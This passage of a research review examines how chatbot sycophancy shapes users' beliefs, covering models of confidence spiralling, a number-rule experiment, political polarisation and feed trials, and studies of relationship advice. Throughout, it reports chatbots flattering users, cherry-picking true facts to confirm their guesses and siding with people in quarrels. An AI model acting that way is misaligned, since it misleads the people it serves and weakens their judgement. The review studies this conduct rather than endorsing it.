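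Each person's confidence changes even though the average stays the same. If 100 women each started out 50% confident that the picture was a Turner and talked to this chatbot for long enough, about half would end up nearly certain that it was, and the rest nearly certain that it was a copy. If they had all started at 80%, about 80 would end up nearly certain it was a Turner. As a group they would know no more than they did at the start, but each would feel that she had looked into the question and settled it.

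Batista and Griffiths stress that this can happen without confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The user's only mistake is to assume that the examples came from the world when they were based on her own guess.

### The number game

To test this on real people, they adapted a puzzle that psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. People tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and to test it with a set like 8-10-12. That set fit both their guess and the real rule, so they couldn't learn from a yes whether their guess was too narrow. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which reports a similar test on language models, only 6 of the 29 got the rule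 right the first time they announced one, and 21 got it eventually.

Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supply the numbers. They recruited 557 people online. Each saw 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot then showed another three numbers and the person guessed again, for three rounds in all. The chatbot chose numbers differently for each group. If someone had guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14.

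| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sets that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sets that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group had a chatbot with instructions to validate their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

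People who used the default chatbot found the rule about as rarely as people whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. People given random numbers found it five times as often, a gap far too large to attribute to chance, although the comparison was exploratory. Other differences in discovery were much weaker. The gap between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), which counts differences in the predicted direction alone.

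The confidence results are stronger. People with the confirming chatbot gained confidence, while people with the disconfirming one lost a lot of it. The same was true among those who never found the rule. The default and confirming chatbots did not differ significantly in how much they raised confidence. The 57-point fall in the random group was mostly appropriate, since seven in ten of them still had the wrong rule. Some of the fall may reflect who stayed to the end, because 16.1% of that group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group.

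Showing people sequences that contradicted their guesses helped less than showing them sequences chosen without regard to those guesses. One likely reason is that a sequence can rule out one wrong rule and still fit another. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but fits "goes up in equal steps", which is also wrong. Random even numbers soon rule out both. If so, a chatbot that habitually argued with its users would not fix the problem, because its evidence would still depend on their guesses.

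The experiment is good evidence that examples built around a guess can raise confidence without improving the guess, even when every example is valid. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because someone who types "increases by 2" may seem to be asking for another example, such as 8-10-12. Batista and Griffiths list this among several possible explanations for the default chatbot's behaviour, alongside training on human ratings. The puzzle was also abstract, and the median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the whole study. Nobody in it used a social media feed or a search engine, and random samples of the truth, though a useful benchmark, differ from what people would see on TikTok.

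### Selecting existing content versus generating it

Neither team simulated a social media feed, so this comparison is an inference from their models. A feed that selects true posts a user will like works much like the strictly factual bot. If the user is nervous about a vaccine, the feed can show her someone's real allergic reaction and leave out the many people who had only a sore arm.

Researchers who have simulated recommendation systems disagree about how much these systems narrow what people see. Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee (2023), in *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation*, ran simulated readers through 40,000 news articles and found that the system quickly exposed them to more extreme articles. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, found that simulated users narrowed their choices over time even without recommendations,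 so the reading people pick for themselves is not impartial either. In their simulations, recommendations reduced this narrowing.

Batista and Griffiths say that search engines and social media filter existing content, while language models generate it on demand, which they call "a qualitatively different dynamic". Chandra and colleagues' results suggest that filtering alone can do plenty of harm. Their factual bot had only two facts to choose from per round, a number they picked for convenience, and two facts include at least one in favour of Turner 64% of the time. With five facts the figure is 92%, and with ten it is over 99%. A feed that can choose among thousands of posts about vaccines could find a supporting one almost every time. For a false belief that many people share, a chatbot's ability to invent support may add little to what a feed can already do.

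A chatbot adds much more when the belief is about the user's own life. Nobody has posted about the woman's watercolour. A feed could show her stories of lost masterpieces found in attics, which might encourage her a bit, but a chatbot could explain that the smudge in the left corner is how Turner painted mist. If she then worried that the paper looked too new, it could suggest that someone had cleaned it. If she decided that a pupil of Turner's was more likely, it could immediately start arguing for the pupil. Each reply would address the hypothesis she had just stated, whether or not any evidence for it existed. If she posted a photograph of the picture instead, a stranger might well recognise it as a print and tell her so.

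Unlike both of the modelled bots, feeds also show users some content that isn't meant to please them. An infuriating post might not be good evidence, but it does show the user that people disagree.

### What the models leave out

The simulated user hears only from the bot for 100 rounds, but real people also have friends, newspapers and sometimes a relative who knows the subject. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much these other sources could help. Suppose the woman keeps telling the chatbot that the picture is a Turner, and also comes across impartial facts elsewhere. If the bot is strictly factual but always sycophantic, two outside facts for each of its replies would be enough to turn her back towards the truth on average. If it always fabricates support, she would need six. Someone who checks one thing with a chatbot during an ordinary day is therefore in much less danger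 than someone who talks to it all night.

Outside evidence may work less well on a person who is already certain than it does in the model, where twelve contradictions undo twelve confirmations. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) uses a different model, in which a belief is like a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Sycophancy and the user's liking for flattery deepen the valleys, and past a certain point only strong evidence can push the ball out of the wrong one. A chatbot that cherry-picks true facts is again the harder case, because the evidence it supplies also deepens the valley. This is a mathematical possibility that the paper did not test on people.

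The user in the two main models also never checks a claim. Real users sometimes do, but probably not the claims that most need checking. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents an economic model in which people look harder at answers that surprise them. They give less scrutiny to answers close to what they already believed, so a company has reason to supply such answers even if nobody rewards agreement directly. Under this model, the woman would look up the chatbot's claim that the paper is too new but not its claim about the mist.

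People are not ideal Bayesians, and this can protect them as well as harm them. In 19.3% of trials in the experiment behind *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants moved away from the AI's position, which the naive user would never do. The modelled bots are also simplified, because they ignore their own earlier replies. But in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who had delusions and found that a chatbot's past messages strongly predicted its later ones.

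It is also unclear how sycophantic real chatbots are in the model's sense. Chandra and colleagues suggest that 50% to 70% of replies is the right order of magnitude, based on the overstated headline rate of 58% from Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths also cite a narrower result from that study, that the chatbot dropped a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. If the user keeps stating the false view, a fabricating bot pushes her away from the truth on average when more than about 17% of its replies are sycophantic. For a factual bot, the threshold is about 42%. The choice of figure therefore matters a lot, since 58% is above both thresholds and 14.7% is below both. Neither figure quite measures sycophancy in the model's sense, because a sycophantic reply in the model can support a true view as well as a false one. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, naive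 users spiralled more often than they did with an impartial bot.

Some chatbots disagree with their users, and a chatbot that can answer a person's exact hypothesis can also refute it. Researchers have used AI conversations to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), participants who changed their minds overwhelmingly credited the tailored facts, evidence and logic that the AI gave them, and few mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise.

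The most serious challenge to the models comes from an experiment in which a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposing leanings closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or working out a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot instructed to imitate ChatGPT's style. This chatbot was sycophantic by their measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had predicted that these people would end up further apart.

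The chatbot also seems to have added knowledge. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to it were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. They were also more confident, but here some of the extra confidence was justified. A real reply, unlike one in the models, can contain several points. If 62% of them support the user, she may not have thought of the 38% that don't. A real chatbot can also work out a tax bill, while the one in the number game could only offer more numbers.

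Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, as the informed user does. In their own mathematical model, a user who correctly anticipates how slanted the advice is can recover the information in it, and sycophancy then does not drive people apart on average. Their data offer some support, since people who used AI less than weekly moved less from their first leaning. But people did not fully correct for the flattery. When the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning, the convergence almost vanished. People also became surer of their original direction, although their choices moved no further apart than without a chatbot.

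These results make it unlikely that a short chat with an ordinary chatbot usually strengthens what a person already believes. They are much weaker evidence about long conversations, because the participants and the chatbot exchanged a total of about nine messages per task, and even a bot that fabricates support every time needs twelve replies to bring the naive user to 99% confidence.

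## Political and factual beliefs: do chatbots push people apart or together?

One of the tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann set was forecasting a company's earnings, which few people have strong feelings about. Political opinions are different because people can hold them for decades and choose their friends by them. Critics have long accused social media of driving people apart politically, and some commentators now hope that chatbots will bring them together.

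People can move apart in two ways. Their positions on an issue can become more extreme, as when one person comes to want all guns banned and another comes to want no limits on them. They can also come to dislike the other party's supporters more, even if their positions don't change. Political scientists call this affective polarisation, and often measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and taking the difference. The chatbot experiments mostly measured positions and the social media feed experiments mostly measured dislike, so it is hard to say which product pushes people apart more.

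### Chatbots with instructions to agree

The best-known evidence that agreeable chatbots harden political views comes from three experiments with a total of 3,285 people, reported by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, a second with a version instructed to validate their views, and a third with a version instructed to question them. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using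 GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points. These changes are small, but they came from one brief chat. Ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. Conlon and Schwardmann also read the research as finding that standard models had no effect on any of the four issues.

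The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested whether agreeable chatbots make people more extreme by supplying facts or by validating them. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to an agreeable one ended up more extreme than those who had talked to a disagreeable one. Without facts, the two groups did not differ. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

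So if a chatbot tells a supporter of gun control that she obviously cares about children, she may like it more without changing her view. Her view is more likely to change if the chatbot gives her four statistics about shootings and none about self-defence. This resembles the strictly factual bot in the simulations, which misled its user using only true statements. However, the experiment compared agreeable chatbots with disagreeable ones, so some of the difference may come from the disagreeable ones making people's views more moderate.

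Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is worrying because people can allow for a bias only if they notice it. Someone who knows that a newspaper is conservative can read it with that in mind, but she may see a chatbot that shares her opinions as sensible rather than biased.

Given a choice, people preferred the agreeable chatbots to the ones that challenged them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, which already agreed with people a good deal. The two results are consistent if people dislike both being argued with and being flattered too heavily.

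Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Their standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and their extra-sycophantic one was far more so. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. The agreeable chatbots in the political experiments probably also flattered people more than most commercial products do, so those experiments are good evidence of what a company could do to its users' opinions but weaker evidence of what companies are doing now.

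### The claim that chatbots moderate opinion

In March 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued the opposite, that language models bring opinion together while social media fragments it. He used simulated users to discuss political topics with several chatbots, and concluded that every chatbot nudges people away from extreme positions. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left. He also found that people who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe in rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, whereas chatbots almost never endorsed such claims.

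James Rosen-Birch attacked the analysis in UnHerd (2026) and described how it worked. The simulated users were themselves language models. Burn-Murdoch gave half of them beliefs drawn from survey data and gave the other half none. After each conversation, he calculated the user's new opinion with a fixed rule:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Rosen-Birch's first complaint is that the 20% is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science* of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people, and an ordinary chatbot answering a question has no such instruction. The complaint is right, but it affects only the size of the result. On a scale from −100 (far left) to +100 (far right), the rule moves a user at +80 who gets a reply at +20 to +68. If the chatbot's position counted for 5% instead, he would move to +77, a much smaller change in the same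 direction.

He also objects that a language model convincing another language model is little evidence of how one convinces a person. By his own account, though, the calculation took changes of mind from the rule, not from the simulated users. The simulated users affected the result only through what they typed. That is still a weakness, since a real voter may be angrier, vaguer or more persistent than a program playing one, and may get different answers.

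A worse problem lies in the rule itself, which assumes that people move towards the position a reply takes, when they may instead move in the direction of its arguments. Suppose the user at +80 gets a reply at +60 that broadly agrees with him and offers five good reasons why he is right. The rule puts him at 76 and counts this as moderation. But in the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, it was the one-sided facts that made people more extreme. The rule could therefore count a sycophantic reply as moderating when it would make a real person more extreme.

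The blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) questions the survey data too. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger reported that the survey was designed to accentuate differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that its far-left position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the movement away from "extremes" was away from ordinary Democratic opinions. The blogger adds that fringe opinions are sometimes right. A chatbot that pulls everyone towards the centre will therefore pull some people away from the truth, so accuracy is a better test of a chatbot than moderation.

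*AI Pandering* (2026) also used simulated users but came to a much gloomier conclusion. Language models played people with various political leanings, which they didn't state outright, and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for the most extreme simulated users.

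Both analyses could be right about what chatbots say. Suppose a chatbot would normally answer a question about immigration at +20, but answers at +50 for a user at +80. *AI Pandering* would count the 30 points the chatbot moved towards the user, and Burn-Murdoch would count the 30 points by which it is still more moderate than he is. Neither analysis can show whether the user would end up at +70 or +85, because neither involved real users.

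The trials with real people give Burn-Murdoch some support. The ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly push people towards more extreme views on gun control, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposing leanings ended up closer together. Their 30 tasks included questions about support for public policies, and the effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks or between subjective and objective ones. A short conversation with an ordinary chatbot quite plausibly moderates opinion slightly or leaves it unchanged, but Burn-Murdoch's calculation adds little to the trials' evidence for this.

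### Chatbots against internet search

The closest comparison with ordinary internet use is *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, first surveyed 2,499 adults just after the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs. Most of those who had done so considered chatbots accurate and politically neutral.

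Luettgau and colleagues then recruited 1,147 people for a randomised trial. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. They researched two of the four topics, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or with an internet search engine, and then rated the statements again. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. There was almost no difference between the groups, except that chatbot users took about 18 minutes and search engine users about 20.

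They conclude that chatbots increased knowledge "to the same extent" as search, which is a slightly stronger claim than their results support. On their statistical scale, doing research had an effect of 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that the two methods are equally good, the whole interval would have to fall within that range, but it extends past both ends. The trial found no sign that chatbots are worse than search, but a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

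A separate set of trials with 1,711 people tested GPT-4o with instructions to be sycophantic or persuasive. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user already believed, yet people's beliefs in true and false statements changed about as much as they did with the ordinary version. These results may differ from those of the gun control and abortion experiments because those experiments measured people's general views rather than their belief in specific claims. A chatbot can encourage someone's general opposition to immigration without getting a specific figure about immigration wrong.

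The UK researchers also found no difference in what they called extremism, but they only measured whether someone's opinion crossed the midpoint of the scale. They would not have counted a person who went from mild to total opposition to immigration, so the trial provides little evidence about whether chatbots make people more extreme.

It also used chatbots from 2024, most likely without web access, and compared them with searches that did not include AI summaries. Chatbots and search engines have probably become more alike since then. An overview by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites research suggesting that people who learn from a language model's summaries may end up with shallower knowledge than those who learn from web search.

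### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Some of the largest changes in belief have come from chatbots that disagree with their users. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

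Later work has found similar results for other beliefs. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants rated their confidence in a theory from 0% to 100% before and after debating a chatbot, which the researchers labelled as a human for some participants and as an AI for others. The chatbot reduced belief even when people perceived it as an AI, which suggests that deference to the machine was not the reason. *Just the Facts* varied the chatbot's instructions and found that the effect disappeared when the chatbot could not use facts and evidence.

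Chatbots therefore seem to strengthen or weaken beliefs through the facts they select for or against them. They also differ most from social media feeds in how readily they can supply relevant facts. A man who doubts the official account of a plane crash because of one odd photograph could spend years on social media without meeting anybody who knows about that photograph. A chatbot can discuss it in its first reply, either explaining it or giving him more reasons to be suspicious.

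These trials don't show that chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs in everyday use, because the researchers told the models to argue with participants. Few believers would ask a chatbot to do that, and participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred chatbots that agreed with them. In research described by the Carnegie Endowment, further training and prompting made models significantly more persuasive but also less accurate.

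### What happens when researchers change the feed

Researchers have tested social media for longer and with many more people than they have tested chatbots. In 2020, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change what people saw around the US presidential election. Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups.

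Researchers ran three later experiments without the platforms' cooperation. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's ranked feed or its chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five new ranking systems, including some that promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties or added reliable news (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

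| Experiment | Who and how long | Change to the feed | Effect on dislike of the other party | Effect on political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users, three months | Chronological order | None detected | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 23,000 Facebook users, three months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected | None detected |
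| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, ten days | More or less partisan hostility | About 2 points on the 100-point scale | Not the main outcome |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, seven weeks | Ranked or chronological order | None detected | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative after switching ranking on; none after switching it off |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, six months | Five alternative rankings | 1.5 points less on the 100-point scale | Not the main outcome |

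The result on like-minded sources is the most relevant to the fear of echo chambers, where people mainly see views that match their own. About half of what a typical Facebook user saw in 2020 came from like-minded sources. Cutting this by a third for three months did not detectably change people's attitudes. A typical feed also includes other opinions. Gauthier and colleagues cite research on Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which software shields people from opposing views.

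Hostility seems to matter more than agreement. When Piccardi and colleagues moved posts with partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes down the feed, people felt warmer toward the other party, and when they moved those posts up, people felt colder. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the change was about as large as the one usually seen in the United States over three years. A private chatbot has no obvious equivalent, since no opponents are in the conversation to be rude. A chatbot could still describe the other side unfairly, but Rathje and colleagues' main measures, which concern people's own positions, would not detect the resulting dislike.

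The Meta results are weaker evidence of harmlessness than they look. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching to X's ranked feed made people more conservative about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but switching away from it had no effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Guess and colleagues only switched the ranking off, so they could have missed any lasting influence from before.

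The effect on X was also a push in one direction, which is different from driving people apart. Chatbots could have a similar effect if one company's model leans consistently left or right. In the UK trial, doing research moved people towards progressive views by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine, so the chatbots had no detectable additional effect.

Stray and colleagues found a real but tiny improvement in the dislike measure. Their overall index, which combined party ratings with questions about social distance, fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and weekly survey questions inside the feed showed no effect, according to their post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. They expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would then write different posts and because they could not change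 the feeds on participants' phones. Both reasons are reasonable, but the larger effects remain a prediction.

These experiments suggest that an individual feed has small political effects, at least on adults who have used it for years. They do not show that social media as a whole has been harmless, because a person given a calmer feed still lives among people who see the usual one. The chatbot trials have the same limit, since they changed one person's conversation at a time.

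### Why a fresh question may differ from a long acquaintance

The chatbot results look less contradictory once we consider the conditions of each study. If a woman opens a new chat and asks what rent control does to rents, the model knows nothing about her and will probably describe the main evidence on both sides. These conditions are close to those of the UK trial, and there is little reason to expect her views to become more extreme. If she or the company has told the model to support her opinions, it may select facts that favor her side, and the gun control experiments suggest that her views will harden a little.

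Now suppose she has complained to the same chatbot about her landlord for three weeks, and it has remembered. She asks the same neutral question, with no instruction to agree. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, which linked memory profiles to more agreement, also studied how models explain politics to users whose context they have. According to Penn State, where some of the researchers work, models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. Shomik Jain, one of the researchers, warns of "an echo chamber that you can't escape" in MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*.

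That goes further than the evidence, because mirroring is the model's behavior, and the research did not follow users' beliefs over time. The political trials on people's beliefs used short sessions, while the feed experiments lasted up to six months. Multiplying 2.68 points by the number of chats someone has in a year would be wrong, because a person who already holds a strong view has little room to become more extreme, and the tenth argument for rent control probably changes a person's view less than the first. But the conspiracy trials show that a single conversation can change a belief for at least two months, so we have no good reason to assume that small shifts in belief always fade.

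The woman's echo chamber would also differ from one on Facebook. No landlord could join the conversation to disagree with her, and she might well think the chatbot was neutral. But she could escape by turning off the chatbot's memory, which is easier than rebuilding a list of accounts to follow.

When Luettgau and colleagues ran their survey, only 9% of respondents named chatbots as a source of political news, against 54% for television and 36% for social media. Any effect on chatbot users would therefore have been much smaller when averaged over the whole country. That share may well have grown since, and the models may not stay as politically moderate as they are now. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how AI companies are becoming entangled in partisan politics. If conservatives and progressives come to use different chatbots, each with its own slant,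 two people could ask the same neutral question and be pushed in opposite directions, even if neither chatbot had any information about them.

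## Advice about quarrels and close relationships

When a woman asks a chatbot whether she was unfair to her sister, it usually has only her side of the story, whereas on a question about rent control it can draw on evidence she has never seen. This makes it hard to say what an accurate reply about the quarrel would be, so researchers have mostly compared chatbots' replies with those of people who read the same account.

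### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on three sets of messages. One set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on the social media site Reddit. The paper's headline result, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. Human replies approved of what the user had done 39% of the time and the models' replies about 87% of the time, so the models approved more than twice as often.

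Those percentages cover only replies that openly approved or disapproved. Cheng and colleagues left out the other replies, which were the majority, because their human checkers often disagreed about whether a reply was neutral or implied approval. An earlier version, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, gives figures for all replies. Models openly approved in about 25% of them and people in 12%, while models openly disapproved in about 3% and people in 19%. In this set, models approved about twice as often as people did, but the bigger difference was how rarely they disapproved.

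Another 2,000 messages came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on each post had blamed the poster. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A commenter explained that parks leave out bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the poster's intention to clean up and faulted the park.

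The paper compares this 51% with a human rate of 0%, which sounds worse than it is because the researchers chose only posts where the crowd had blamed the poster. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have cleared about half the posters. The result can't separate flattery from lenient morals or poor judgement. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) comes closer. It reports that seven models judged posts from the same forum more leniently, or less clearly, when replying to the poster than when judging the case independently, so some of the approval depends on who is asking. Hearing only one side can't explain all of the approval, since Reddit's commenters had also read only the poster's account.

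The remaining 6,560 messages were single statements about questionable behaviour, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. With unclear replies again excluded, the models approved of the behaviour in 47% of cases on average. Individual models ranged from 22% to 71%, and there was no human comparison.

Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that companies have since replaced, such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5. They reached some of the models through developer interfaces. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares such interfaces with the ordinary apps. Given the difference stated in its title, the 2025 rates may not exactly match what app users saw.

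Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 real conversations from March and April 2026. Users asked for personal guidance in roughly 38,000 of them, and 12% of these guidance conversations were about relationships. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. Claude sometimes agreed that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. These figures imply that about 1,100 conversations, fewer than one in 500 of the whole sample, contained sycophantic relationship advice.

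Users argued with Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where users argued back and 9% of those where they didn't. A Reddit poster who wears down one critic still faces the others.

The 25% isn't directly comparable with the 87%, because Anthropic looked for excessive agreement while Cheng and colleagues counted any open approval. But a company does seem able to change the rate. On a test that continued conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic used its own model to grade its own product, and it says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training examples it wrote to reduce this sycophancy.

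### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three randomised trials with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from r/AmITheAsshole. In one quarrel, a man spending Christmas at his brother's house told his family that his wife was six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife had miscarried three weeks earlier and spent the rest of the day in tears. Some participants read a reply saying that he had done nothing wrong and shouldn't feel guilty, while others read one that called his timing inconsiderate. In the other trial, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or found them at fault.

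| Trial | Participants | Feeling "in the right", agreeing minus disagreeing reply | Willingness to repair, agreeing minus disagreeing reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, eight-message chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are points on a scale from 1 to 7. Repair meant apologising, doing something to make things better or changing something about oneself. Participants with imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. In it, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

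The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about the friend or relative involved. A one-point change from a single short chat is still substantial. One possible reason for the change is that the agreeing chatbot brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies.

### Flattery from a person works too

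In the trial with labels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. An AI had written all of the replies, and the text was the same under both labels. People trusted the reply more when they thought it came from a person, but the label did not significantly change how far flattery shifted their judgement.

Lujain Ibrahim, who led the research on training warm models, then tested labels with Myra Cheng and colleagues. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but they felt about as much in the right as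 people who saw no banner, and were about as willing to repair the relationship. The trial could have missed a very small benefit.

So if a woman's best friend, or a stranger on Facebook, told her that she had treated her sister perfectly fairly, it would probably affect her much as the same words from a chatbot would. This suggests that the harm is a familiar one. Chatbots may make it more common because they are available at any hour and because, in the 2025 tests on general advice, the models approved of what users had done about twice as often as people did.

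The results of these trials are fairly favourable to social media. For the imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues based the disagreeing replies on arguments from Reddit comments, which they had GPT-4o rewrite in its own style. In effect, they compared what a chatbot had said about a quarrel with what strangers online had said. The strangers raised the objection that the chatbot left out, and people who read that objection were more willing to apologise.

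But r/AmITheAsshole isn't typical of social media. People post there because they want a verdict, and the commenters have no ties to them. Someone who complains about her sister on Instagram will hear mainly from her followers, who may be as partial as any chatbot. The trials don't cover that case. Honest comments on Reddit can also be brutal. In the general advice set, one commenter called a poster who had grown close to a younger colleague toxic, selfish and deluded, while Claude's reply to the same message praised the poster's integrity. It isn't clear that either reply would have helped.

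### Compared with a chatbot that condemns you

The disagreeing chatbot in the live trial wasn't neutral either. It was instructed to treat the user's actions, politely, as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which makes the one-point gap hard to interpret. Suppose a man who has talked to nobody would give himself 4.5 out of 7 for being in the right. The trial would show the same gap if the agreeing chatbot raised him to 5 and the condemning one lowered him to 4, or if the agreeing one left him at 4.5 and the condemning one lowered him to 3.5. In the second case, the flattery would have had no effect.

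Conlon and Schwardmann similarly object that the design can't show how using AI differs from deciding without it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They say that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

The problem matters more because Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous quarrels for this trial, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. If reasonable people could take either side, a chatbot that condemns the user is no more accurate than one that approves. The agreeing chatbot may therefore have discouraged some apologies that users did not owe.

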